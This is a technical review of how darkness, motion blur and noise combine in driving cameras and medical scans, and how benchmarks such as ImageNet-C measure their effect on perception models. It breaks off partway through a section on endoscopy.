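# Combined image degradations in autonomous driving and medical imaging, and the safety of deployed perception models

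## Image degradations and how their effect on a model is measured

A perception model is a trained model that turns an image into a judgement about what is in it. Carmakers use perception models to find pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings in images from a car's cameras. Clinics use them to look for signs of disease in X-rays, scans and photographs of the eye. Some images in both settings are poor, and a poor image can have several faults at once. To measure how these faults affect a model, researchers usually add them to good images with software, one fault at a time.

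A frame from a car's front camera on an unlit street might be almost black and grainy, with streaks from the moving headlamps of other cars. A person in a dark coat near the kerb shows up as a patch of slightly lighter grey. Many times a second, the model has to separate that patch from the background, draw a box around it, label it a pedestrian and attach a confidence score. A photograph of a diabetic patient's retina might be dark because the flash was too weak and blurred because the eye moved during the exposure. The model has to decide whether the picture shows diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the small blood vessels whose early signs include red dots a few pixels across. It usually gives one verdict for the whole picture, without drawing a box.

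A model can fail on either picture because the darkness and the blur have removed so much information that nobody could find the pedestrian or the red dots. It can also fail when a person could still find them with some effort, because its training included too few similar pictures.

A degradation is any loss of image quality that arises while a device takes, processes or sends an image. A corruption is an artificial degradation that software applies to a clean image for a test. Its severity level is the strength of the effect, usually from 1 to 5, with 0 for none. A compound degradation, as in both pictures above, is two or more degradations in the same image. The literature uses these terms more loosely. For example, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) also uses "corruption" for faults that arise in a real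 camera. With the stricter usage, a reader can always tell a simulated fault from a real one.

Distribution shift is a difference between the images in a model's training set and the images it processes in use. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on one hospital's images that does worse on images from another hospital with different equipment, although doctors can work with both. According to *ACDC* (2021), which introduced a set of driving images taken in adverse conditions, the best-known large driving datasets consist mostly of daytime images in clear weather, so a dark, wet street is unlike most of the training data as well as hard to see. Degradation and shift can also occur separately. A new scanner may produce sharper images than the old one and still make a model less accurate. If a training set includes many night images, a dark street is no longer a shift, but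 the darkness still hides objects.

### Error rate, average precision and SSIM

For a model that gives one answer per picture, the usual score is the error rate, the share of pictures it gets wrong. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 good retinal photographs, 100 of which show disease, and gets 60 wrong. Its error rate is 6%. On darkened and blurred copies it gets 150 wrong, or 15%. This loss can be reported as a rise of 9 percentage points or as 2.5 times as many errors, which sounds much worse. Error rate also treats all mistakes alike. A model that labeled every photograph healthy would miss every case of disease, but its error rate would be 10%, lower than the real model's on the degraded copies.

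A detector has to find an unknown number of objects, so its score must account for both missed objects and false detections. Average precision (AP) does this on a scale from 0 to 100. The tester ranks the detector's boxes from most to least confident and, at each correct box, records the share of boxes so far that are correct. AP is the average of these shares over all the objects present, with a zero for each missed object. Suppose a scene has four pedestrians and the detector produces five boxes, ranked correct, correct, wrong, correct, wrong. The shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, the missed pedestrian adds a zero, and AP is 69. In a darker copy of the scene, the detector produces only four boxes, ranked correct, wrong, correct, wrong. The shares are 1 and 0.67, the two missed pedestrians add two zeros, and AP falls to 42. Published benchmarks use various smoothed versions of this calculation.

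AP also depends on how much a detector's box must overlap the true box to count as correct. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels cover 120 in total, so their overlap is 0.67. That detection is correct at a threshold of 0.5 but false at 0.75. Blur that softens a pedestrian's outline can therefore lower AP slightly at the first threshold and substantially at the second. Two AP figures are comparable only if they were computed at the same threshold.

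SSIM, the structural similarity index, measures how closely an altered image resembles the original, without using a perception model. Identical images score 1. Suppose a small patch has pixel values with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Halving every pixel value reduces the mean to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.1. SSIM multiplies two factors, leaving aside two small constants that prevent division by zero. The first compares the means and equals 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5² + 0.25²) = 0.8. The second compares the pattern of light and dark. It is twice the covariance of the two patches divided by the sum of their variances, which is also 0.8 here, so the darkened patch has an SSIM of 0.64. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the original patch instead gives an SSIM of 0.67. Halving the brightness and then adding the same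 noise gives 0.36.

The darkened patch and the noisy patch have almost the same SSIM, but a model would not necessarily do equally badly on them. SSIM also requires a clean original for comparison, which a real night frame lacks. It is therefore mostly useful for simulated degradations, where the tester starts with the clean image.

### ImageNet-C, the standard test

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard test. It uses the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that a model has to sort into 1,000 classes. Each of 15 types of corruption is applied separately at five severity levels, which makes 75 altered versions of the image set. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Developers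 can use four extra types to check their work before the real test. The model should not have trained on any of the corruptions.

Shot noise, the random variation that occurs because light arrives as individual photons, illustrates how the levels work. YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. For images of ordinary size, the code gives a white pixel an average of 60 photons at level 1 and 3 at level 5, then draws a random count around that average. The typical variation is the square root of the average count, so it grows from about 13% of the signal at level 1 to about 58% at level 5. The image looks slightly grainy at level 1 and is covered in heavy speckling by level 5.

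The same level is not equally severe for every type of corruption. Level 3 fog may hide an object that level 3 brightness leaves visible. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older image classifier, instead of averaging plain accuracy. For each type, they add up the model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. If a model's error rates for motion blur add up to 240% and AlexNet's to 320%, the model's corruption error is 75%. The main score is the mean over all 15 types, called the mean corruption error (mCE).

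ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images and an mCE of 76.7. This mCE means that, on average over the corruption types, it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 76.7% of the corrupted images wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error first and so compares how much the two models' errors rise. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this version because its errors rose slightly more than AlexNet's, though it started from a lower clean error and still made fewer mistakes on corrupted images. Anyone reporting how much a degradation hurts a model therefore has to specify whether they mean its error on degraded images or the increase from its clean error.

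### What ImageNet-C leaves out

The clearest omission is combinations. ImageNet-C measures what motion blur does to a picture that is otherwise fine, and what noise does to a picture that is otherwise fine. Anyone who wants to know about the dark street frame has to guess from the separate figures, perhaps by adding up the losses, and the benchmark offers no way of checking the guess. (The separation is not quite perfect even here: Hendrycks and Dietterich save the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also carries a little compression damage.)

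The Python package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, available on PyPI, applies one named corruption at one severity per call, so a tester can combine two corruptions by passing the result of one call to another. The number of tests is a bigger obstacle than the software. Fifteen corruption types make 105 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of severity levels, so a full test of pairs alone would need 2,625 versions of the image set, compared with 75 in ImageNet-C. Some later benchmarks have moved toward testing combinations. Wang and colleagues list one, Continuously Changing Corruptions, that applies corruptions in random pairs.

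The other omission is night. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their "brightness" corruption as varying with daylight, which suggests that it both brightens and darkens images, but the copy of their code in YAMLE only brightens them. It adds between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the level, to the brightness of every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and cuts off anything above 1. At level 5, a dark pixel at 0.2 becomes a mid-grey 0.7, and every pixel that started at 0.5 or above reaches maximum brightness. This imitates overexposure reasonably well. The changes that the adapters list concern image size, motion blur and the removal of one function, so the original code very probably only brightens images too.

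None of the other ImageNet-C corruptions simulates darkness either. The contrast corruption moves each pixel towards the image's mean, which leaves the average brightness unchanged. Shot noise imitates a shortage of light, but the code scales the result back up, so the image looks roughly like a grainy daylight photograph. A good brightness score on ImageNet-C is therefore no evidence that a model works at night. A later benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, includes a separate low-light noise corruption, according to Wang and colleagues.

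### The claim that faults rarely occur alone

The missing combinations matter if real faults occur together. In *TESTNAV*, a paper on searching for harmful combinations of corruptions, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (August 2026) write that brightness shifts, motion blur and noise "rarely occur alone in deployment settings such as autonomous driving" and medical imaging. For driving, they cite *Multi-weather city* (Muşat, Fursa and colleagues, 2021) and *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024). For medical imaging, they cite *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* (Chuah, Yan and colleagues, 2024).

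This claim is about how often faults coincide, so it needs different evidence from a claim about how much they harm a model's performance. To test it, researchers would have to collect images from cars or scanners without selecting for quality, score each one for darkness, blur and noise, and count how often each fault occurs alone and with others. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 frames are dark and 1,000 are blurred. If the two faults were independent, about 100 frames would have both. A count of 700 would show a strong link, and only 300 frames would be blurred without also being dark. The result depends heavily on how severe a fault must be to count. Every digital image contains some noise, so with a low enough threshold no fault ever occurs alone and the claim is trivially true. If the threshold is the point where a model starts to make mistakes, the claim is substantial and might be false.

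A tester can measure how much a combination of degradations harms a model without knowing how often, or even whether, it occurs on a road. The tester adds darkness, blur and noise to clean images, separately and together, and compares the model's errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness averages a model's accuracy over corruptions, weighted by their approximate real-world frequency. The ImageNet-C score instead gives all 15 corruption types equal weight.

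The three cited studies mostly measure how much degradations harm a model's performance, not how often they occur together. Muşat and colleagues use neural networks to turn overcast street scenes into night, wet or snowy ones and then add raindrops on the lens. They also test on real bad-weather pictures, including 14 night scenes with droplets from one large driving dataset, but they selected these pictures for the test, so their number does not measure how common such scenes are. Hao and colleagues apply eight camera corruptions one at a time, with "Bright" and "Low-Light" as separate types. Their combinations pair a failing camera with a failing laser scanner, and they do not combine darkness, blur and noise in one image. Chuah and colleagues add artificial faults to medical images. In all these simulations the researchers choose which faults appear together in an image, so the simulations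 cannot measure how often those faults occur together in use.

The image experiment by Arif and colleagues does not settle the matter either. It combines speckle noise, a frosted-glass blur, pixelation and the ImageNet-C brightness corruption on 10,000 small everyday photographs, so it does not cover motion blur, night scenes, roads or medical scans. They cite the co-occurrence of degradations in their introduction as a reason for the work, but they do not test it. The claim may well be true, because there are physical reasons to expect blur and noise in images of dark scenes.

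## Why darkness, motion blur and noise arrive together in a driving camera

The main physical reason is a shortage of light. Each pixel in a camera sensor measures the light that reaches it during a set exposure time. On an unlit street, very little light arrives. The camera can compensate with a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves, or by amplifying the signal, which makes noise more visible. *RobustCLEVR* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2023) describes the same chain, in which low brightness leads to longer exposures or a more sensitive sensor setting, and these lead to motion artefacts or noise.

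### From the street to a pixel value

The width of the lens opening, the aperture, limits how much light enters the camera. Each pixel turns a share of the photons that reach it into electrons and stores them until the exposure ends. Shot noise makes the number of electrons vary, typically by the square root of the average. A pixel that collects 600 electrons on average varies by about 24.5, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also about 24.5. For a pixel that collects 10 on average, the ratio is about 3.2.

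The sensor also adds noise. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* (Lin, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) lists several sources, including small fixed differences between pixels, rounding errors, and dark noise, which comes from electrons released by heat rather than light. Dark noise grows with exposure time and doubles with every 8 °C of warming. These sources hardly matter by day. Suppose they add up to an error of 3 electrons. When the signal is 600 electrons, shot noise is much larger than that error. When the signal is only 10 electrons, the error raises the total noise from 3.2 to 4.4 electrons and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio to 2.3.

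The sensor then amplifies the signal. A gain of 8 raises the dark pixel's value from 10 to 80, but it also raises the noise from 4.4 to 35, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 2.3. Gain therefore makes visible the noise that was already there but too dark to see.

### The exposure trade-off

The length of the smear behind a moving object follows from simple geometry:

Blur in pixels = sideways speed × exposure time × focal length in pixels / distance

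The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one pixel. A 4 mm lens over pixels 4 micrometres wide has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. *A Dataset and Model for Realistic License Plate Deblurring* (2024) uses the same quantities to set the exposure of a roadside camera.

A car crossing at 15 m/s, 20 m in front of this 1,000-pixel camera, moves 45 cm during a 30 ms exposure. At that distance a metre spans 50 pixels, so every point on the car smears over 22.5 pixels, almost the width of a pedestrian at the same distance. A 5 ms exposure shortens the smear to 3.75 pixels but collects only a sixth of the photons, which cuts the shot-noise signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of 6).

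Lin and colleagues point out that blur is proportional to exposure time, while the signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of exposure time. Halving the exposure therefore halves the blur but lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about 30%. This trade-off is worthwhile by day because there is plenty of light.

At night the camera often reaches its limits on exposure time and gain, and the picture is dark, blurred and noisy. Suppose that at dusk it takes a well-exposed picture in 5 ms without any gain, and that the light then drops to a hundredth of that level. At 30 frames a second, an exposure cannot last longer than 33 ms, so the camera raises the exposure to 30 ms, six times as long, and the gain to its maximum, say a factor of 8. Together these brighten the picture by a factor of 48, but it needs a factor of 100. The picture is therefore only about half as bright as it should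 be, its blur is six times as long, and its shot-noise signal-to-noise ratio is about a quarter of what it was at dusk.

Real photographs show the same trade-off. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) includes photographs of fast-moving objects taken at about 0.25 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, by four synchronised cameras with different exposure times. All four used their maximum gain of 18 dB, a factor of about 8. The short exposures had severe noise and the long ones had motion blur. The scenes were indoors and the researchers chose the exposure times by hand, so the photographs confirm the mechanism but don't show how often a car's camera faces this trade-off.

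The mixture also varies within a single frame. In a night picture, a parked car and a cyclist in front of it may both be noisy, but only the cyclist is blurred. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, criticise the usual test corruptions for blurring near and far objects equally, and vary the blur with distance instead. Their low-light corruption darkens the image and adds noise in one step, but doesn't add blur.

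### How much exposure a detector needs

Lin and colleagues also tested how the trade-off affects object detection by running YOLOv5m, a widely used detector, on simulated images of a stop sign in light of 50 lux. The detector found a sign 100 pixels wide at an exposure of only 1 ms, but a sign 32 pixels wide needed 5 ms. When the smaller sign was still, detection remained good up to about 75 ms, beyond which overexposure degraded it. When the sign moved sideways at 200 pixels per second, this upper limit fell to about 20 ms, when the smear was just 4 pixels long. For the larger sign, the same movement lowered the limit only from 84 to 78 ms.

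The usable exposure times for the small moving sign therefore range from roughly 5 to 20 ms at 50 lux, which is brighter than most street lighting. At 10 lux, the sensor would need about 25 ms to collect as much light from the sign as it did in 5 ms at 50 lux, and the sign's movement would blur it too much over that time. This rough extrapolation, which ignores gain, suggests that no single exposure time would work at 10 lux.

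The simulation uses a single greyscale sign, a basic lens model and a shutter that exposes all pixels at once, so its exact limits shouldn't be applied to real cameras. An older simulation, *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), also found that exposure matters most in low light. In those conditions, the best exposure time, 12 ms, gave a detection distance of about 130 m, while the other two gave 35 m or less. The comparison is extreme because those two were 100 and 1,000 times shorter.

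### Rain, glare, vibration and tunnels

Darkness causes long exposures and high gain but not rain. Still, rain at night degrades the image more than the separate effects of rain and darkness would suggest. A drop on the lens bends light from elsewhere in the scene and is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft blob that blurs whatever is behind it. At night, it can also spread the glare of an oncoming headlamp across part of the picture.

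Wet asphalt makes this worse because it partly acts as a mirror. It reflects much of the car's own headlamp light forward, away from the camera, so the road surface looks darker, and it reflects light from oncoming cars towards the lens. If the exposure control shortens the exposure to compensate for these bright patches, a pedestrian between them appears even darker and noisier in the image.

Vibration and steering blur the picture even when nothing in the scene moves. When the camera rotates, the smear near the centre of the image, in pixels, is the rotation speed in radians per second times the exposure time in seconds times the focal length in pixels, whatever the distance to the object. A jolt that turns a camera with a 1,000-pixel focal length at 10 degrees per second produces a smear of about 5 pixels at 30 ms and less than 1 pixel at 5 ms. Exposures are longer in the dark, so a pothole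 that is harmless at noon can cause harmful blur at night.

Tunnel exits combine faults differently. From inside the tunnel, the exit is many times brighter than the walls, so no single exposure suits both. When the car emerges, its camera may still be using the long exposure and high gain set for the tunnel, and the first frames will be overexposed and blurred until the exposure control adjusts. If that takes five frames at 30 frames a second, a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 5 m in the meantime.

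### What denoising and compression do to the mixture

Before a person or a model sees an image, the raw pixel values usually go through an image signal processor, which fills in missing colours, reduces noise and brightens the dark tones. Lin and colleagues note that manufacturers generally tune these steps for human viewers, and that it is still uncertain whether this also helps a perception model.

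Each pixel normally sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the processor fills in the two missing colours by estimating them from neighbouring pixels. This spreads a random error in one pixel to the pixels around it, turning fine grain into small coloured blotches. Test corruptions that draw a separate random error for every pixel don't reproduce these blotches.

Denoising works by averaging. If the processor replaces each pixel with the mean of a three-by-three block, independent noise falls to a third, but so does the contrast of a bright line one pixel wide. Good denoisers are designed to preserve edges, but in a very noisy frame a faint edge looks like a random fluctuation, and a distant pedestrian's coat may be removed along with the noise. Averaging over successive frames preserves more detail in still objects but can leave a ghost image behind moving ones.

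Shortening the exposure removes motion blur but adds noise, and the stronger denoising needed to remove that noise brings back some blur.

Compression comes last, if the system uses it. A car's own model may read uncompressed frames, but recorded or transmitted video is usually compressed. A video encoder saves space by discarding fine, low-contrast detail. Noise is also fine detail, and it takes many bits to store because it is unpredictable. At a fixed data rate, the encoder therefore has to store everything in a noisy frame more coarsely, which causes blocky patches and lost texture. A blurred frame without noise is much easier to compress.

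The order of these steps matters in a simulation. Movement blurs the light before it becomes a signal, and the sensor adds noise afterwards, so a real camera records sharp grain on top of a smeared object. *Low-light Image Restoration with Short- and Long-exposure Raw Pairs* (2020) models a long exposure in this order. It blurs the light, samples it through the colour filters, adds noise and then cuts off values outside the sensor's range. If a tester adds the noise first, the motion blur smooths it away and the image is less degraded than one from a real camera.

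*Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026), a review of methods that combine several exposures, recommends correcting noise, lost detail and brightness together, preferably in the raw data. Brightening a short exposure also amplifies its noise.

### LED flicker and blur by day

Lengthening exposures to avoid LED flicker can blur a picture even in bright sunlight. Many LED lamps, including those in traffic lights and vehicles, switch on and off very quickly. *ISET-LFM* (Jamdar, 2026) states that such lights look steady to people above about 90 Hz but vary in brightness on video. At 90 Hz, one cycle lasts 11 ms. If the lamp is lit for a tenth of each cycle, a 1 ms daylight exposure misses the light entirely in about four frames out of five, and a red traffic light looks off in those frames. *Solving Automotive LED-Flicker & HDR Imaging Challenges*, an account by the sensor maker OMNIVISION, lists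 failure to detect signs and signals among the dangers.

An 11 ms exposure always catches a full pulse, but it smears the crossing car from the earlier example over about 8 pixels, while a 1 ms exposure would smear it over less than one. The longer exposure also lets in 11 times as much light, so the sensor needs a way to avoid overexposure. Some sensors split each pixel into two light-collecting parts that can use different exposures. Jamdar describes a "fundamental trade-off with motion blur" in these designs. *HDR image sensor with LFM and reduced Motion Blur* (Bitan and Hamami, 2020), a Samsung patent, describes a split-pixel sensor meant to reduce the blur.

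None of these sources measures how much flicker control blurs ordinary daytime footage. The mechanism is well founded, but the size of the effect depends on the sensor. This blur also occurs without darkness or much noise, so it is an exception to the claim that the three occur together.

### Sorting degradations by cause and appearance

Becker, Weiss and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute IOSB in Germany propose a way to separate these cases in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026). They label every degradation by its main cause (the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing, or the transfer of data through the system) and by its main appearance, such as noise, blur, weather or illumination. They form 12 groups from these labels.

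A lens out of focus, a moving object and an overactive denoiser can all soften a pedestrian's outline by a similar amount, so the label "blur" isn't enough to identify the cause. Defocus depends on the lens settings and the distance, and a shorter exposure doesn't correct it. Motion blur runs in one direction and shrinks in proportion to the exposure time. Smoothing by the denoiser is often uniform across the image and tends to increase with a shorter exposure, because there is more noise to remove. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that copes with the standard artificial blur may still fail on motion blur or defocus that looks similar.

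They also measured how strong the usual severity levels are, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares an altered image with the clean one pixel by pixel. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. At 20 dB the typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range, and in their tables 50 dB means no measurable change. The figures below compare ImageNet-C-style corruptions with a set used by ARNIQA, a model that rates image quality.

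| Corruption | Set | Level 1 (dB) | Level 3 (dB) | Level 5 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | ImageNet-C style | 27.5 | 22.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur | ARNIQA | 50.0 | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| Motion blur | ImageNet-C style | 23.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Motion blur | ARNIQA | 50.0 | 27.7 | 23.8 |
| Shot noise | ImageNet-C style | 22.1 | 15.6 | 10.5 |
| Darkening | ARNIQA | 36.0 | 24.0 | 12.4 |

By PSNR, the strongest motion blur in the ARNIQA set changes an image about as much as the weakest in the ImageNet-C style. PSNR is a safer guide here than the SSIM values in the same tables, which are hard to reconcile with it. The two level 5 Gaussian blurs have almost the same PSNR, but the reported SSIM loss is 12 times as large for one as for the other. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure shows how much a detector's performance drops.

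By these figures, when level 3 blur is combined with level 3 noise, the noise is nearly three times as strong in terms of squared pixel error. The combination may also not resemble any real exposure. In a given scene and light, a longer exposure increases motion blur and reduces noise, whereas a tester can increase both independently.

Becker and colleagues' taxonomy doesn't explain why faults occur together. They place darkness, motion blur and noise in three separate groups, test degradations one at a time, and say that the taxonomy simplifies compound effects.

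### How far better cameras weaken the link

A lens with an opening twice as wide lets in four times as much light. In the example of the crossing car, the camera could then use the 5 ms exposure and still collect two thirds of the photons that the narrower lens collected in 30 ms. The smear would stay at 3.75 pixels, and the signal-to-noise ratio would fall by a factor of only 1.2 instead of 2.4. However, a wider opening reduces the range of distances in focus and usually requires a larger, more expensive lens.

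Larger pixels also collect more light, but fewer of them fit on the same sensor, so a distant pedestrian covers fewer pixels. Upadhyay, Farrell, Wandell and colleagues (2023) simulated 13 cameras with different lenses and pixel sizes to study such trade-offs. According to Lin and colleagues, AP in those simulations rose with camera sharpness and fell with distance.

Another remedy is to add light. *Quality Assessment of High-Speed Motion Blur Images for Mobile Automated Tunnel Inspection* (2025) describes cameras that inspect tunnel walls from a moving vehicle under strong lamps, which allow exposures as short as 50 microseconds. Its tests used 15,000 and 40,000 lux. A car cannot light a public street that brightly without blinding other road users.

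Wide-dynamic-range sensors record very dark and very bright areas in the same picture, which helps with headlamps and tunnel exits. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2025) compares two such designs in simulated night and tunnel scenes. Many car cameras get this range by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that this can cause motion artefacts on fast objects, because they move between exposures.

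Newer sensors can give each pixel extra storage for electrons, which keeps pixels in bright areas from overflowing during a long exposure. In an interview with AutoSens, which organises conferences on vehicle sensors, the engineer Gabriel Bowers describes this as a common way to suppress LED flicker without losing bright detail. The extra storage makes long exposures more practical, but objects still move during them, and it doesn't add photons to the dark parts of a night scene.

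Better cameras therefore lower the light level at which the trade-off begins to degrade images, and a good one may work well on a lit street where a cheap one does not. These studies simulate images, photograph staged scenes or describe hardware, and none measures how often the faults still coincide in unselected road footage. A carmaker whose cameras log the exposure time and gain of each frame could make a first estimate fairly cheaply, without anyone having to label the images. It could combine those logs with the car's speed and rate of turn to calculate how many frames are likely to be both blurred and noisy.

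## Why exposure, motion and noise are linked in medical images

Medical imaging involves much the same trade-off between noise and movement as a car's camera at night, but the limit on the signal is different. It is the radiation dose for X-rays, time for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and largely the width of the pupil for photographs of the retina.

### X-ray and CT

An X-ray detector measures the photons that pass through the body, so its images contain shot noise, as camera images do. With 10,000 photons per detector element, the relative noise is 1%. At a quarter of the dose, 2,500 photons arrive and the relative noise doubles to 2%.

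Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray measurements from many angles into cross-sections of the body. Taifour, Tliba and colleagues (2026), in *CT-DegradBench*, simulate CT faults with a model in which the average number of photons depends on the tissue in the way:

Photons detected = photons sent × e^(−s)

Here s is the total attenuation along the beam's path. The model also adds electronic noise from the detector, which matters most when few photons arrive. Body size strongly affects noise because the number of photons falls exponentially with s. At an attenuation of 0.2 per centimetre, a typical value for soft tissue, 10 cm of extra tissue cuts the number of photons by a factor of 7.4 and makes the relative noise 2.7 times as large.

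The scanner can compensate by sending more photons. At a given voltage, the number of photons depends on the X-ray tube current multiplied by the exposure time, and the current has a maximum. *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography* includes a test of this limit with artificial chests, at a rotation time of 0.28 seconds. The scanner could not supply enough current to meet the stricter noise targets for the larger chest, which represented an obese patient. Relaxing the target from 15 to 20 (a higher number allows more noise) halved the dose for the medium chest. It lowered the dose for the large chest by only 9%, because the scanner had never reached the dose that the stricter target required.

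A higher voltage produces more penetrating photons but doesn't remove the limit. The scanner in *Effect of Body Mass Index in Coronary CT Angiography* could supply 740 mA at 120 kV and only 635 mA at 140 kV, and the noise in obese patients differed little between the two settings.

Once a CT scanner's tube current and voltage are at their limits, only a longer exposure collects more photons. Slowing the rotation from 0.28 to 0.5 seconds would collect 1.8 times as many and cut the noise by about 25%, but a beating heart would also have 1.8 times as long to move. A car's camera has the same tradeoff between noise and motion blur at night, once its gain is at the maximum.

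Breast screening provides direct clinical evidence of this trade-off. In 2009 a Scottish screening unit had to repeat 236 examinations because of blur. Coltart, Blythe and Hair (2011), in *Mammographic image unsharpness*, looked for predictors of these recalls among women who attended that year. The odds of a recall for blur doubled with an exposure 350 ms longer or a breast 12 mm thicker. For a breast 60 mm thick, raising the tube voltage by 2 kV lowered the odds by about 39%, probably because it allowed a shorter exposure. Thicker breasts need longer exposures, so multiplying these effects as if they were separate risks would be wrong.

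Much of this blur comes from breathing. Bisset (2013), in *Clinical audit of technical recall data for blur*, reports that recalls for blur fell after an English unit began asking women to hold their breath, from 104 in a sample of 8,467 (about 1.2%) to 31 in a sample of 9,072 (about 0.3%).

In chest CT, movement depends more on the patient than on the dose. According to *Standardization of a CT Protocol for Imaging Patients with Suspected COVID-19*, movement accounted for most of the lower-quality images, and noise alone for only 2%. The scan settings usually had little effect on movement as long as a rotation took half a second or less. A fast scanner therefore weakens the link between noise and blur, much as a wider lens does on a car camera.

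CT also has combinations of faults that a camera lacks. Where the beam crosses the shoulders or pelvis, so few photons get through that the image contains streaks as well as noise. Metal implants have a similar effect. Taifour and colleagues simulate five mixtures: noise with blur, with streaks, with metal, with the false patterns caused by too few viewing angles, and with both metal and blur. The blur simulates limited detector sharpness rather than patient movement, so their benchmark doesn't cover the trade-off between dose and movement.

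Severity labels can also be misleading for mixtures. Taifour and colleagues label each mixture with the level of its strongest component. At the top level, blur with noise has a mean SSIM of 0.61, while noise alone has 0.56, so by this measure the mixture is closer to the original image. This is probably because some mixtures pair the strongest blur with weaker noise. They made all these images from good scans of ten patients. They say that CT faults often occur together, which is physically plausible, but they don't count how often.

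### MRI

MRI measures radio signals from hydrogen in the body and uses no X-rays, so staff can scan for longer to collect more signal without adding to the patient's X-ray dose. Combining four scans quadruples the signal but only doubles the noise, because random errors partly cancel. This doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, but a two-minute scan takes eight minutes. Halving the width of each small cube of tissue that the scanner measures gives finer detail but leaves an eighth of the signal, and restoring the signal-to-noise ratio then takes 64 times as long.

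Few patients can keep still for long. *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset*, which describes matched brain scans with and without movement, gives the long scanning time as the reason movement affects MRI more than CT or ultrasound. In *Quantifying MR head motion in the Rhineland Study*, head movement was about 29% greater after 35 minutes in the scanner. A longer scan therefore leads to more movement, both because there is more time to move and because people move more as the session goes on.

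Movement looks different in MRI because the scanner measures the strength of wave patterns that make up the image, rather than recording it point by point. It measures patterns of different widths and directions, one group at a time, and a computer adds them together. If the head moves between measurements, the patterns no longer match, and faint, displaced copies of the skull or other edges, called ghosts, can appear across the image. *Characterisation of Children's Head Motion for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* lists ghosting, blurring and changes in signal strength as the visible effects of motion.

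Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, examined scans from 775 patients with a suspected stroke at a Danish hospital. An MRI examination consists of several scans, called sequences. Sequences with visible movement lasted 210 seconds on average, compared with 175 seconds for the others. This fits the trade-off, but averaging doesn't explain the difference, because the affected sequences used slightly fewer averages (1.4 compared with 1.5). They were also more often three-dimensional or of a type sensitive to bleeding, so the type of scan may explain part of the difference.

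Much faster scans don't eliminate motion artefacts. In *Clinical Impact of Ultrafast Cranial MRI Implementation in Children*, a study of children under six, nearly three quarters of the examinations took less than two minutes in total, but 40% had pronounced motion artefacts. Nearly all were still good enough for their purpose, and only one child needed a repeat scan under sedation that day.

### Retinal photography

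A retinal camera sends a flash through the pupil and collects the reflected light through the same opening. Halving the pupil's diameter reduces its area to a quarter. A brighter flash or higher gain can compensate, but the patient's comfort limits the flash, and gain amplifies the noise.

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, photographed the eyes of patients with diabetes without using drops to widen the pupils, and measured the pupils of 141 patients. The mean diameter was 4.28 mm where the software could analyse the images, 3.49 mm where it could not, and 2.65 mm where staff could not obtain a full set of images. Judging by area, a 2.65 mm pupil admits about 38% as much light as a 4.28 mm pupil. The software could analyse the images of only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm.

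A small pupil increases the range of distances in focus, as a narrow aperture does in any camera. It can still cause blur indirectly, because it dims the preview and makes the right focus harder to find. A cataract, or clouding of the lens, affects the image more directly. It blocks some of the light and scatters the rest, which darkens the picture, lowers its contrast and softens its edges.

*Modeling and Enhancing Low-quality Retinal Fundus Images* (2020) describes how to simulate poor retinal photographs by changing the brightness, contrast and colour of a clean one, adding uneven lighting, and then applying blur and artefacts. The results are closer to real poor photographs than images with only one fault each. The paper also notes that the camera sets its exposure automatically, so stray light in the room can affect the image's brightness.

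### Endoscopy, ultrasound and microscope slides

An endoscope carries a camera and a lamp into the gut or another hollow organ. Light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so a fold of tissue 1 cm away receives about 25 times as much light as a wall 5 cm away. If the exposure is set for the wall, the fold turns white, but a setting that suits the fold leaves the wall dark and noisy. Movement of the doctor's hand and the organ also blurs the image.

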